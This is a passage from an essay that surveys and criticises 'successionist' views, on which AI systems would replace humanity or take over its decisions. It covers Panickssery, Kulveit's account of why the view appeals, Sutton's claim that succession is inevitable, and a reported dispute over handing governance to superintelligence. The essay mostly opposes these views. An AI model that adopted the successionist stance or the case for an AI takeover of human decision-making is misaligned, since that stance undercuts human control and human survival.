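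People at the symposium wanted different things. Transhumanists hope to improve human beings and keep some version of them going, while others would accept descendants who had left humanity behind. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) calls it a false symmetry when critics treat enthusiasm for improving humanity and hostility to humanity as two sides of one attitude. The difference matters because someone who wants to extend human life may have good reason to oppose a plan to end it.

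A researcher at a large AI company told Vox reporter Sigal Samuel that he would not mind if human beings disappeared. He reasoned that AI systems learn from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. This is at most a claim that humanity would be remembered. Having learned from *Middlemarch* doesn't settle whether a machine is an heir to human history, a finisher of it or an automaton.

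Faggella's metaphor of one torch lighting another also leaves out that people, unlike torches, have plans, and that most of them want to live and to see their children grow up. Even if the successors would be happier than we are, people already have a claim not to be killed or prevented from having children.

Nina Panickssery argues in *Why I Am Not a Successionist* from a preference for her own kind. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value on which only biological humans counted. But she would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she feels similarly about humanity. She would accept very gradual change if each generation gave rise to the next and approved of it. She contrasts the evolution of chimps into humans with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good,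 peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. (Humans in fact evolved from an ancestor they share with chimps, but this doesn't affect her point.)

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that he had an inborn preference for hurting people who opposed him and worked hard to suppress it. Being natural is indeed a poor defence of a preference, and people have used a preference for their own kind to excuse racism. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over.

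Panickssery's comparison with her family supports a narrower, more defensible conclusion. Parents love an adopted daughter as they love any other child, so they care mostly about their relationship with her, not her genes. People have such relationships with one another and with the children they hope to raise. This gives them good reason to refuse replacement now, but much less reason to insist that whoever is alive in a million years must have human bodies, particularly if those beings came from us gradually and still cared about what we had begun.

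*Alignment and Succession* argues more bluntly that a lineage may go on living and holding power even if someone has "proved" that something else would be more optimal. A commenter asked whether this was just another claim about what would be optimal. It need not be, since a tenant can refuse to give up her home to a more deserving family without claiming that the world is better if she stays.

Panickssery also says that if extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. She therefore agrees with Lavazza and Vilaça about that case, and disagrees with people who would choose replacement without such a threat. Some avoid the choice by calling succession inevitable. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who holds this view and says we should not resist succession. But something inevitable can still be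 worth postponing, as most people think their own deaths are.

Kulveit proposes a reason why such ideas spread whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous but also want to think of themselves as good, and this conflict is uncomfortable. A story in which machines are humanity's rightful heirs removes the discomfort, because in it the builders are heroes and the future is good. Other parts of the story console people who are sad about becoming obsolete or afraid of being on the wrong side of history. Kulveit thinks the story is false and dangerous, but his main aim is to explain its appeal.

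One commenter complained that it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same post about people who worry about AI safety. The complaint is fair, since a consoling belief can be true. Kulveit's explanation still gives builders a good reason to check their reasoning, especially since Velleman warns that people mistake a settled feeling for an understanding of what happened. Someone satisfied by the neat ending of a story that runs from the first cells to the last machine may not notice that it leaves open whether the machines could feel anything.

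Humans might also survive but lose control of their history. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a dispute about whether AI companies are in effect planning to let their systems take charge. Axios reported that executives were pushing back against what they considered a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied holding this view and called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". Mowshowitz considers the report's framing uncharitable. But he thinks that no company has a workable plan for building superintelligence while keeping people in control, and that the best alternative he knows of is not to build it.

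A handover of this kind would leave everyone alive, so counting deaths or future people would not show what had changed. People might be healthy, comfortable and as numerous as before, while machines decided which scientific questions to pursue and which injustices to repair. Musk has said that people would then be like pet Labradors. The comparison is unkind, but the loss is real. People could have very good lives, as a Labrador can, but the important achievements around them would not be their own.
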